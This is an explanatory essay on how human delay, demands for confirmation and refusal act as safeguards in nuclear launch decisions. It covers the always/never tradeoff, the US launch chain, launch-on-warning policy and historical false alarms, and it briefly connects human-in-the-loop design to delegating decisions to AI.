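# Human hesitation as a safeguard in nuclear decisions and in delegation to AI

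## What is the always/never tradeoff, and where do people stand in a launch decision?

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and communications through which a government orders or withholds the use of its nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can give the order, a rule that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Several times since 1945, a faulty warning or a crew under strain has brought a nuclear power close to using its weapons by mistake, and more than once somebody in the system waited, checked or refused. Human hesitation is a person's delay, demand for confirmation or refusal when a system or an order calls for an irreversible act. Nuclear strategists have long asked how well it works as a safeguard. The question now matters outside the nuclear field too, as governments and companies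 choose which irreversible decisions to hand to artificial intelligence.

In the hardest case, described by The Japan Times (2017), a military officer wakes the president at 3 a.m. and reports that Russia has just launched 100 intercontinental missiles, which will arrive in half an hour or less. No warhead has landed, and the evidence is tracks on a screen. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a disarmament specialist at Princeton, said the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles.

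A president would have only minutes to decide whether to launch, because incoming missiles would arrive in under thirty minutes and several other steps have to fit into that time. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, allows two minutes for crews to launch land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, which leaves at most eighteen to twenty-eight minutes for everything else. In that time, warning crews have to recognise the attack, officers have to report it, and somebody has to reach the president and explain the options. Ronald Reagan recalled that this would have left him six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

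A president who believes a false alarm may start a nuclear war. The opposite error is a missed attack, a real one that nobody recognises or answers in time. Waiting for better evidence makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, and no sensor eliminates this tradeoff. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear strategy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

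### Always and never

The always/never tradeoff is between making sure a nuclear weapon always works when the proper authority orders its use and making sure nobody ever uses it otherwise. Improving one often worsens the other. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the problem its usual name. His testimony to US senators, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), described this "always/never dilemma" as central to command and control.

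Both halves of the tradeoff affect whether a war starts. Feaver argued that if a rival believed a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a powerful reason to strike first and early in a crisis. Unreliable weapons are therefore dangerous even to people who hope never to use them. But a single detonation could also set off an escalation that threatens civilisation. The two demands conflict in ordinary design choices. If more commanders have the authority and the means to fire, an enemy gains less by killing the leadership, but more people could fire without permission or in the confusion of battle. Feaver sees no single best balance, because the right one changes with technology and with the state's rivals.

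In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians must control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. The decision therefore can't be left to whichever officer has the best view of the battle.

The "never" half also has a gap. Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that American nuclear weapons must not be launched or detonated by accident or without presidential authority. If the president believed a false alarm and ordered a strike, the order would be genuine, the codes would match, and the crews would do what they trained to do. On a literal reading, nobody would have broken the rule. Knight-Boyle similarly says that locks, keys and codes make a launch without the president's order extremely unlikely, but that preventing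 a launch based on a miscalculation depends on people.

Feaver's work also supplies the standard labels for how states strike the balance. Under assertive control, the central leadership keeps the physical ability to use the weapons, and if it dies or loses its communications, the weapons stay unused. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can fire them when the leadership is out of reach. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes the first kind of force as failing safe and the second as failing deadly. Assertive control guards against unauthorised use, but the arsenal may "fail impotent" when the country needs it.

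Narang argues that two categories are too few, because every state hands over the ability to fire at some stage and states differ in when they do so. Pakistan appears to hold its weapons tightly in peacetime but would probably release battlefield weapons to their users early in a war with India. China seems to wait as long as it can, possibly until after a nuclear strike on its own territory. During the Cold War the United States delegated in peacetime, so a missile submarine's crew could fire even after losing contact with Washington. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that delegation early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even when neither side has crossed a declared red line. Delegation also changes whose hesitation matters. An officer who guards a disassembled weapon in peacetime cannot launch it, but a week later the same officer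 may have a usable weapon, and hesitating could then prevent a launch.

### Delay, demand for confirmation, refusal

People use "hesitation" for kinds of behaviour that have quite different effects. The clearest testimony on the differences comes from General Robert Kehler, who from 2011 to 2013 ran US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

Delay means letting time pass without acting, as when a president waits to see whether the warheads land. A person needs no argument or authority to delay, but delay protects people only if nothing happens until that person acts.

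Someone who demands confirmation waits for a good answer before acting, and the launch may then go ahead. A warning officer might ask whether a second sensor shows the same missiles, or a commander might ask why an order has come. Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) that if he had received an order that skipped the proper process, he would have replied, "I am not ready to proceed." He could imagine saying "Wait. Stop." even when time was short. Speaking to Knight-Boyle, he distinguished this from disobedience and said an officer's duty is to ask for more information before anyone talks of saying no.

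Refusal is a decision not to act on the order at all. American military law requires it when an order is illegal. When a senator asked Kehler what would happen after a refusal, he said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy official, said the president would probably tell the defence secretary to order the commander to comply, and would replace one or the other if the commander still resisted. A refusal therefore holds only as long as the person who refuses stays in the post and nobody can bypass them.

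Demanding confirmation, delaying and refusing also do different amounts of harm if the attack is real. A demand for confirmation holds up the response for the minutes that the check takes, while a refusal can prevent the response entirely. The harm from a delay can fall anywhere between these, depending on when the delay ends.

### From sensor to crew

The American launch chain is the best documented, and Knight-Boyle reconstructs it in detail. It begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Computers at ground stations process the data and pass them to NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Nobody makes a judgment at this stage, but people influence it beforehand by certifying and testing the sensors and links.

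The duty crews at NORAD and Strategic Command are the first people who can stop the process. They have to say how confident they are that the tracks are an attack. They can report low confidence or look for a second source that works on a different physical principle, such as ground radar, though radar picks up an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after launch. Raising a doubt at this stage has few consequences, because no one has yet woken the president. Doubt also has less weight in a crisis. Knight-Boyle expects the warning to go up the chain if the crews' confidence is high and intelligence supports it, especially if the country is already in a confrontation.

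The next step is an assessment conference. Kehler describes it as a call to which officers add advisers, then more senior people, and finally the president if necessary. Each person on the call can ask for another look before more people join. In a large surprise attack, most of these steps would not happen, and the head of Strategic Command or the duty chief at the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president immediately.

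The president then talks to advisers in an emergency conference, which becomes a formal decision conference once they discuss strike options. The advisers can question or object, but they have no veto. Although the president has less time than most people in the chain, only the president can use every form of hesitation, including doing nothing until the attack lands.

To give an order, the president proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and can send it within a minute. An officer there could still ask questions, but how much room there is to do so depends on whether the president or the military starts the process, a distinction Feaver drew at the Senate hearing. If the president asks for a nuclear strike when no missiles are in the air, a great many people, including lawyers, would want to know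 why. If the military wakes the president to report an attack, lawyers have already vetted the prepared options, and the officers handling the order are the same people who reported the attack. Feaver expected them to carry out whatever the president decided.

The launch crews act last and have the least influence over the decision. They check the message against codes in a locked safe, enter the strike plan, and turn their keys. Kehler, who spent part of his early career in a launch control centre, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had no way of knowing whether a target was legal and relied on his superiors to judge that. The system is designed on that assumption, and McKeon said it should spare a 23-year-old lieutenant from making that judgment.

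The voting rules for a launch weaken refusal further. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire. Even if all six officers in the other three crews refused, the missiles would still launch. Blocking the launch would take a refusal from at least one officer in each of four crews. Individuals have more power to stop a launch on a submarine, where it reportedly requires four particular people, including the captain. Nobody can recall any of these missiles after launch.

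This sequence describes the worst case. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, stresses that a launch decision should come at the end of a long process, and that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks. That time would give people at every level above the crews more chances to hesitate.

### Locks, keys and orders given in advance

Most devices in the system strengthen one side of the tradeoff and weaken the other. A coded lock, or permissive action link, keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, and limits the number of tries. American forces fitted such locks to weapons stationed near possible battlefields, where an enemy or a rogue unit might seize them. The lock supports "never" but works against "always" if the code cannot reach the crew. British missile submarines avoid that risk by carrying everything the crew needs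 to launch. Narang adds that a coded lock only delays unauthorised use, since someone with enough time might get past it.

The two-person rule has the same purpose. It prevents anyone except the president from launching alone. In a missile squadron, the two officers in a crew must turn their keys together, which protects "never". But any two crews in the squadron are enough to launch, which protects "always" because the missiles can still be launched if an enemy destroys three of the control centres.

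Authentication codes prove where an order came from. They belong mainly on the "never" side because they keep out impostors. They also let a crew act within minutes without asking for reasons, but a mistaken order will pass authentication if it comes from the right source.

Airborne command posts serve the "always" side of the tradeoff. One type of aircraft stands ready to take over from the Pentagon's command centre, and another from Strategic Command's. The second type can launch land-based missiles if the missiles' control centres are out of action. These aircraft can also make it easier for a president to hesitate, because one who trusts that command will survive the first warheads has less reason to hurry.

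Predelegation goes furthest towards "always". A leader authorises subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. Feaver and Geers say that it defeats an enemy's plan to cut off the leadership, is legal, and costs almost nothing compared with hardened communications. The danger is that a commander who must be able to act after losing every link to Washington cannot depend on a code from Washington, and so is able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below. It is not publicly known whether any American predelegation remains in force.

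Tight control can also be self-defeating. Feaver warned that when superiors restrict a unit so heavily that it cannot do its job, the unit invents workarounds that the superiors may not know about or understand.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's position relative to an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person watching it stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

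In practice, the three positions differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A person in the loop can prevent the act by freezing, so all three forms of hesitation work. For a person on the loop, delay has the same effect as consent, and asking a question helps only if it pauses the machine. Hesitation by a person out of the loop has no effect.

American officials have consistently placed their own system in the first group. "Nothing happens automatically," Kehler said at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Feaver told the senators that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. He conceded that people bring risks of their own, but said they can also catch errors. Blair (2007) described the same arrangements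 as "quasi-automatic" and as going to war by checklist.

A person is involved at every step after the computers, but most of those people have a script, a time limit and a strong presumption that the order is lawful. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) accordingly calls a legal requirement for a human in the loop essential but insufficient. Feaver wanted reforms that gave the president and advisers longer to assess a warning, even expensive ones, so long as they did not leave the arsenal unusable in a crisis.

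## Why plan to launch on warning, and what did the critics say?

Much of the time pressure on a president comes from missiles in fixed silos. An enemy knows where every silo is, and if its warheads are accurate enough, they will destroy most of the missiles that haven't been launched before the warheads arrive. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land. Launch under attack usually means the same thing, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the two terms one definition, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, sometimes used "launch under attack" to mean a more cautious policy, in which its commanders would wait for confirmation of the attack but not for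 evidence of massive destruction.

### The fear for the silos

By the 1970s the United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in concrete silos some seven miles apart. A Soviet warhead had to land within 100 or 200 yards of a missile to destroy it, and an attacker needed a couple of thousand accurate and fairly reliable warheads to destroy them all. These figures come from Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the American government, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987). He said Soviet missiles weren't accurate enough in the early 1970s. By 1980 the Pentagon expected that they soon would be. Defence Secretary Harold Brown, in a report quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980), wrote that planners had to assume a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles in a very short time. At the end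 of 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981), the Soviet Union had more than four times as many warheads on intercontinental missiles as the United States had silos.

In a paper on the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, the Congressional Research Service (1981) used an official assumption that each Soviet warhead had an 85% chance of destroying the shelter it hit. Two warheads per shelter would therefore leave 2.25% of the shelters (15% of 15%) intact. If the Air Force hid 100 missiles among 1,000 shelters, about two missiles would survive such an attack. Many people who wanted the MX on land disliked the shelter scheme, and launch on warning was one of the three leading alternatives they proposed.

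Putting several warheads on one missile made the problem worse. Two Soviet warheads could destroy a Minuteman carrying three, so the attacker would destroy more warheads than it used, and attacking an MX in a silo would destroy even more. Garwin called this self-induced vulnerability. He also thought the alarm was partly meant to win support for new missiles. Two Soviet warheads had long been able to destroy some 600 submarine warheads in a single port, yet nobody had called that an irresistible temptation to attack.

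### Thirty minutes, or ten

Garwin put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched missile to the silo fields at 10 to 15. Satellites should detect both soon after launch. According to a U.S. Senate document from the 96th Congress (1979–1981), a coastal radar then picks up the submarine missiles within minutes, and the northern radars pick up the intercontinental ones several minutes later.

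The American missiles also need time to escape an attack. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the Air Force, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. By that estimate, a president would have to decide at least seven minutes before the incoming warheads arrived to save the missiles.

| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
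|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Satellites detect it | soon after launch | soon after launch |
| Ground radar detects it | about minute 10 | within minutes |
| Last moment for the president's order | about minute 23 | between minutes 3 and 8 |
| Time between radar detection and that moment | about 13 minutes | a few minutes at best, perhaps none |

In the better case, the warning crews, the conference of officers and the president have about thirteen minutes in total after the second sensor reports. That figure depends on how long it takes to send and carry out the launch order. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft and missile maker, allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the order and eleven more for crews to receive, check and execute it, which would cut the thirteen minutes to about five. Blair, a former crew officer, told the National Security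 Archive that the analysts were wrong and that the launch took three minutes at most.

A competent attacker would send submarine missiles along with the slow ones. The submarine missiles could hit radars and command posts first, or explode above the silo fields to keep the Minutemen from taking off, which planners called a pindown. In 1981 Pentagon analysts studied a case in which the command system was struck 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile appeared. They concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, decide and send the order. A false report of a submarine missile off Oregon once woke William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

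### From bombers that could turn back to missiles that could not

The first American answer to a surprise attack was reversible. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes Positive Control, a system President Eisenhower approved in 1958. On warning, nuclear-armed bombers would take off and circle at fixed points near Soviet territory. They could return, and would go no further without a second order. A president who doubted the warning could therefore still protect the bombers from destruction on the ground.

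Missiles could not be recalled, which removed that middle course. In 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would ever permit launching them "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system". The board preferred sensors that would confirm nuclear explosions on American soil. But engineers were working to make missiles launch faster. During the Cuban missile crisis two years later, the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could launch in thirty seconds.

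Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, took both sides on launch on warning within about a year. In November 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes' warning was enough to assess an attack, consult the president and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious when a general later used launch on warning to justify buying warning satellites. McNamara said the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs". He wanted instead to have enough well-protected missiles that some would survive an attack.

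Strategic Air Command's planners returned to the idea of launching on warning in 1968. They judged it the best military answer to a pindown but "politically unacceptable", and expected the objections to fade as satellites improved. The next year, the Nixon White House prepared to denounce the policy in public as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on its staff, noted that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected the new satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, few enough for some people to find the policy workable.

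Crews practised launch on warning while officials argued about it. Blair estimated that he did so a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and he recalled that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, had told Soviet counterparts in 1970 that relying on fallible warning signals would be very dangerous. A general in the Soviet delegation resented being asked about launch on warning and told an American general that any military man should know the answer.

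The option entered the American nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, for Minuteman missiles only. Planners extended it to bombers and submarines during the 1980s.

### What its supporters argued

Supporters mostly wanted the Soviet Union to know that a launch on warning was possible. In 1970 Harold Brown, who later became defence secretary, wrote that the capability would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the attacker might use its best missiles on empty silos. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, added that it gave a president an alternative to absorbing the attack and retaliating with what was left. A president might fire 200 or 300 Minuteman missiles at military targets away from cities. The National Security Archive doubts that a strike of that size would have contained the war.

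This kind of deterrence didn't require a promise to launch. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it was no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard". The RAND analysts had reached a similar position that year. They wanted the technical capability so that no adversary could assume the missiles would stay in their silos, but they opposed announcing it and didn't think the land-based missiles' survival was important enough to justify relying on it.

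Supporters also trusted the sensors more than the critics did. The McDonnell Douglas analysts considered the chance of a false alarm from one system negligible and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems "infinitesimal", provided the two measured different physical effects.

People often count Garwin among the critics, but he argued that the capability to launch under attack was stabilising on both sides. A state that fears losing its missiles and cannot launch them under attack can use them only by striking first, so he hoped the Soviet Union had the capability too. His reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the capability moves the dangerous haste from the days before an attack to the minutes after a warning, when the evidence consists of sensor reports.

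### What the insiders objected to

Paul Nitze, one of Washington's most hawkish officials, said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he admitted that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 later showed what was wrong with the "infinitesimal" estimate. Independent sensors protect against one sensor's mistake, but an exercise tape or a faulty chip downstream of the sensors can still put false missiles on the screens. Even sensors that work perfectly can detect only missiles, not whether the warheads are armed or whether anyone meant to fire.

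Odom criticized the plan itself in 1979, shortly before the first of those alarms. He wrote that the American warning network was "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missiles was under way. He also argued that the American missiles would mainly hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and that if the president then ordered a larger strike, the explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads in the second. He wanted the option cancelled. His memorandum probably went no further than his superior.

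Analysts in President Carter's Pentagon were more worried about the person deciding. They accepted that a credible option to launch on warning might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a way to preserve the missile force. Each president and every potential successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly, and if the president couldn't be reached, authority would have to pass within minutes to a survivor who had been briefed. A president could decide that fast, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A related review warned against forcing a "use or lose" choice when there were other choices. Defense Secretary Harold Brown still kept the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence until the missiles became less vulnerable.

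The main alternative to launching on warning was to rely on missile submarines. American submarines on patrol can retaliate after an attack has landed, so a president who waits can still respond. Garwin (1997) used this point in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* to argue that taking American missiles off alert would not tempt anyone to attack. Jeremy Stone and Paul Warnke, two arms control advocates, wrote in a 1998 proposal to the president that few experts still thought launching on warning was necessary.

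In *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether the United States needs to launch its silo-based missiles on warning to keep enough of them. They simulated Russian attacks on the 400 current American silos 10,000 times for each of four attack sizes, assuming that Russian missiles were perfectly reliable. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired every deployed ballistic missile it had. Russia has 126 silos, which would take two American warheads each, and twelve bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines, which would take four each. Hitting all of these would take 300 warheads, leaving 100 of the original 400 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, those 300 warheads would have little left to hit,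 and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the remaining targets.

The calculation is strongest for the all-out attack. In a smaller attack, Russia would hold many missiles back, and the 205 surviving American missiles would have to cover those as well. The calculation also leaves out the command system that orders the missiles to fire, which the 1981 Pentagon study had found to be weaker than the missiles themselves.

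Montoya and Kemp make a second argument that doesn't depend on the numbers. They assume the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it launches early, so launching early adds to the chance of nuclear use only when the warning is false. Supporters of launch on warning can answer that an enemy that expected to destroy the leadership first might doubt the United States would retaliate. But that concern supports building a command system that can survive an attack as much as it supports launching quickly.

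Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could weaken confidence in a second strike (retaliation by forces that have survived an attack). Montoya and Kemp see no sign of this yet and say the United States could reinstate launch on warning if it happened. Garwin argued in 1987 for keeping the ability to launch on warning because the discovery that submarines could be located might come suddenly. The disagreement is largely about how much notice a government would get, which past experience can't settle.

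### Having the option and relying on it

Garwin called launch under attack "very valuable" as a last resort but said "one should not plan to rely on" it. American policy has made nearly the same distinction since Ronald Reagan's presidency. His 1981 directive on nuclear weapons said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very unsure of its response. It also told commanders to be ready to launch bombers on warning, since bombers could turn back. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review keeps the capability and says the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response".

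Presidents have disliked launch on warning but left it in place. As a candidate, George W. Bush called quick launch an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War, and Barack Obama asked for planning to rely on it less. Three former heads of US Strategic Command, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have called for abolishing it. Part of the obstacle was legal. Burr notes that from 1996 Congress barred the executive from taking missiles off alert on its own. In the launch chain that Knight-Boyle reconstructed in 2025, the president still receives a warning while the incoming missiles are in flight.

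The distinction matters to strategists, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not have to launch on warning. It matters less inside the command system, because an option that expires in minutes works only if crews train for it, officers report quickly and somebody wakes the president at once. These preparations create pressure to decide before impact, even when policy allows the decision to wait.

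### Russia and China

Russia has better reasons to rely on early launch. Garwin explained in 1997 that it kept a larger share of its warheads in silos, had few missile submarines at sea, and had lost several warning radars when the Soviet Union broke up. It also feared for its command system. The Soviet leadership had partly addressed that fear with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leaders were dead. The Archive thinks President Putin's public remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest a policy of striking back on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes that the Soviet Union had such a policy. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that Russian and American leaders both keep the option of retaliating before confirming a detonation.

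Neither side can easily give up launch on warning unilaterally. Garwin argued that taking only Russian missiles off alert would make them more vulnerable, and that taking both sides' missiles off alert would fail if one side expected to restore its missiles first. He suggested burying silos under 20 metres of earth with sensors on top, so that each government could see the other begin to dig.

China is moving towards launch on warning, although Narang had placed it among the states that wait longest to hand over the ability to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense judges in its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) that China probably made progress in 2024 on what it calls an early warning counterstrike, a launch after warning but before the first detonation. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four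 minutes, and large radars can then check the report. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. They have probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to such a response. General Adams, the American defence intelligence chief, said in April 2026 that Chinese nuclear missiles were at higher readiness than before (The Washington Times, 2026).

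China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeats that China will never use nuclear weapons first and will strike "only after being attacked". It also lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about twenty years, but the white paper doesn't specify whether "attacked" means that warheads have landed or only that missiles are on the way. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era* reads the wording on rapid response as a sign of a launch-under-attack posture. If that reading is right, a false alarm could lead China to use nuclear weapons first while believing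 it was keeping its promise.

### What a minute of doubt costs

By Montoya and Kemp's figures, if a president waits for the first detonation and the Russian attack is real, the United States loses between 195 and 298 of its 400 silo missiles. The missiles on submarines on patrol will still be there an hour later, so a president who doubts the warning can wait without losing them.

An early minute of doubt destroys no silo missiles, but it uses up part of the fixed time that everyone in the chain shares, and once that time runs out, most of the missiles may be lost. A warning officer who asks for a second look is doing what the "never" half of the always/never tradeoff requires, but under launch on warning, the check also reduces the president's time to decide. In a submarine attack, three minutes of checking could use up all of that time.

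## What stopped the false alarms from becoming launches?

The United States brings the president into a launch decision through a meeting called a missile attack conference. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), found in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that nobody had ever convened one. Every American false alarm up to then had ended at a lower level, usually within minutes. In most cases, procedure required the duty officers to look for confirmation. In one case, a duty officer held back from raising the alarm further, although the rules required him to do so.

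### The Moon and the dead telephone lines

On 5 October 1960, a new US Air Force missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing the echo. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about three hundredths of a second, but one from the Moon takes two and a half seconds. The designers had not allowed for an echo that late, and the equipment treated it as coming from something much nearer.

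The first American warning satellites were still years away, so the officers had no second kind of sensor to check. By the usual account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack that day very unlikely. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon. Slemon broke no rule by asking, but the check depended on someone thinking to ask.

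On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha lost its lines to Thule and to NORAD at the same time. The screens showed no missiles, but officers believed the lines ran by separate routes, so losing them all together looked like the start of an attack. Headquarters sent bomber crews to their aircraft, and they started their engines. The doubt lasted some minutes, until a B-52 bomber circling near Thule reported by radio that the base was intact. The Air Force kept a bomber there for this purpose, so the check this time came from procedure. The lines had all run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The remedy was to route them separately.

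### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software in November 1979 with a simulated world war that was meant to run on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack appeared on the live displays instead. The National Security Archive says newspapers distorted the event by reporting that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, a claim many later accounts repeat. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

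Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm in a report to President Carter (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and a later National Security Archive posting puts the total at 1,400 ballistic missiles. Within sixty seconds, officers in Omaha and at the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

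Meanwhile ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Kimball writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Gulf News cites a New York Times report of a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. His department had reasons to play the incident down, but his report to the president was secret, was written within two weeks, and is the most detailed of the three accounts.

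The officers who doubted the warning were following procedure. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and they began the verification required for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty chief called a threat assessment conference, the level below the one that includes the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension between the superpowers also made people sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult, though there was no military confrontation that would have made a surprise attack seem likely.

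Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and how a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia let test data through on 6 March. Officers recognised both errors at once. NORAD had given all users 72 hours' notice of the second test and kept them on an open telephone line, new precautions that made the test data easy to recognise. NORAD also built a separate test site in Colorado Springs. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO expected the site to prevent another error like the one in November.

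### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos, at random. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), traces three incidents to this equipment. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The memo gives this sequence for the morning of 3 June:

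| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| under 2 | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
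| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The alert lasted much longer than the uncertainty about whether it was real. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that officers recognised the data as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

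Everyone already thought the data were wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure all the command posts knew it. But convening it automatically prepared the Pacific commander's airborne command post for takeoff, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred despite a software change meant to catch the error. Crews went to their bombers again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists the 6 June incident as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says officers kept it below that level. Hart and Goldwater don't list it as one either.

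On both days, Strategic Air Command's duty officer followed instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. The instructions allowed this before confirmation because bombers can wait with their engines running or turn back. Afterwards, the command told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers, which added a hesitation that the old procedure lacked. NORAD also removed missile numbers from the test message, added better error checks, and installed a display of what it was sending out. Until then, its staff could not see the false warnings they were transmitting. After the alarm of 3 June, Carter's national security adviser circulated a fact sheet (Brzezinski, 1980) describing a secure telephone connection that would stay open between the command centres until a review of the whole system was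 finished.

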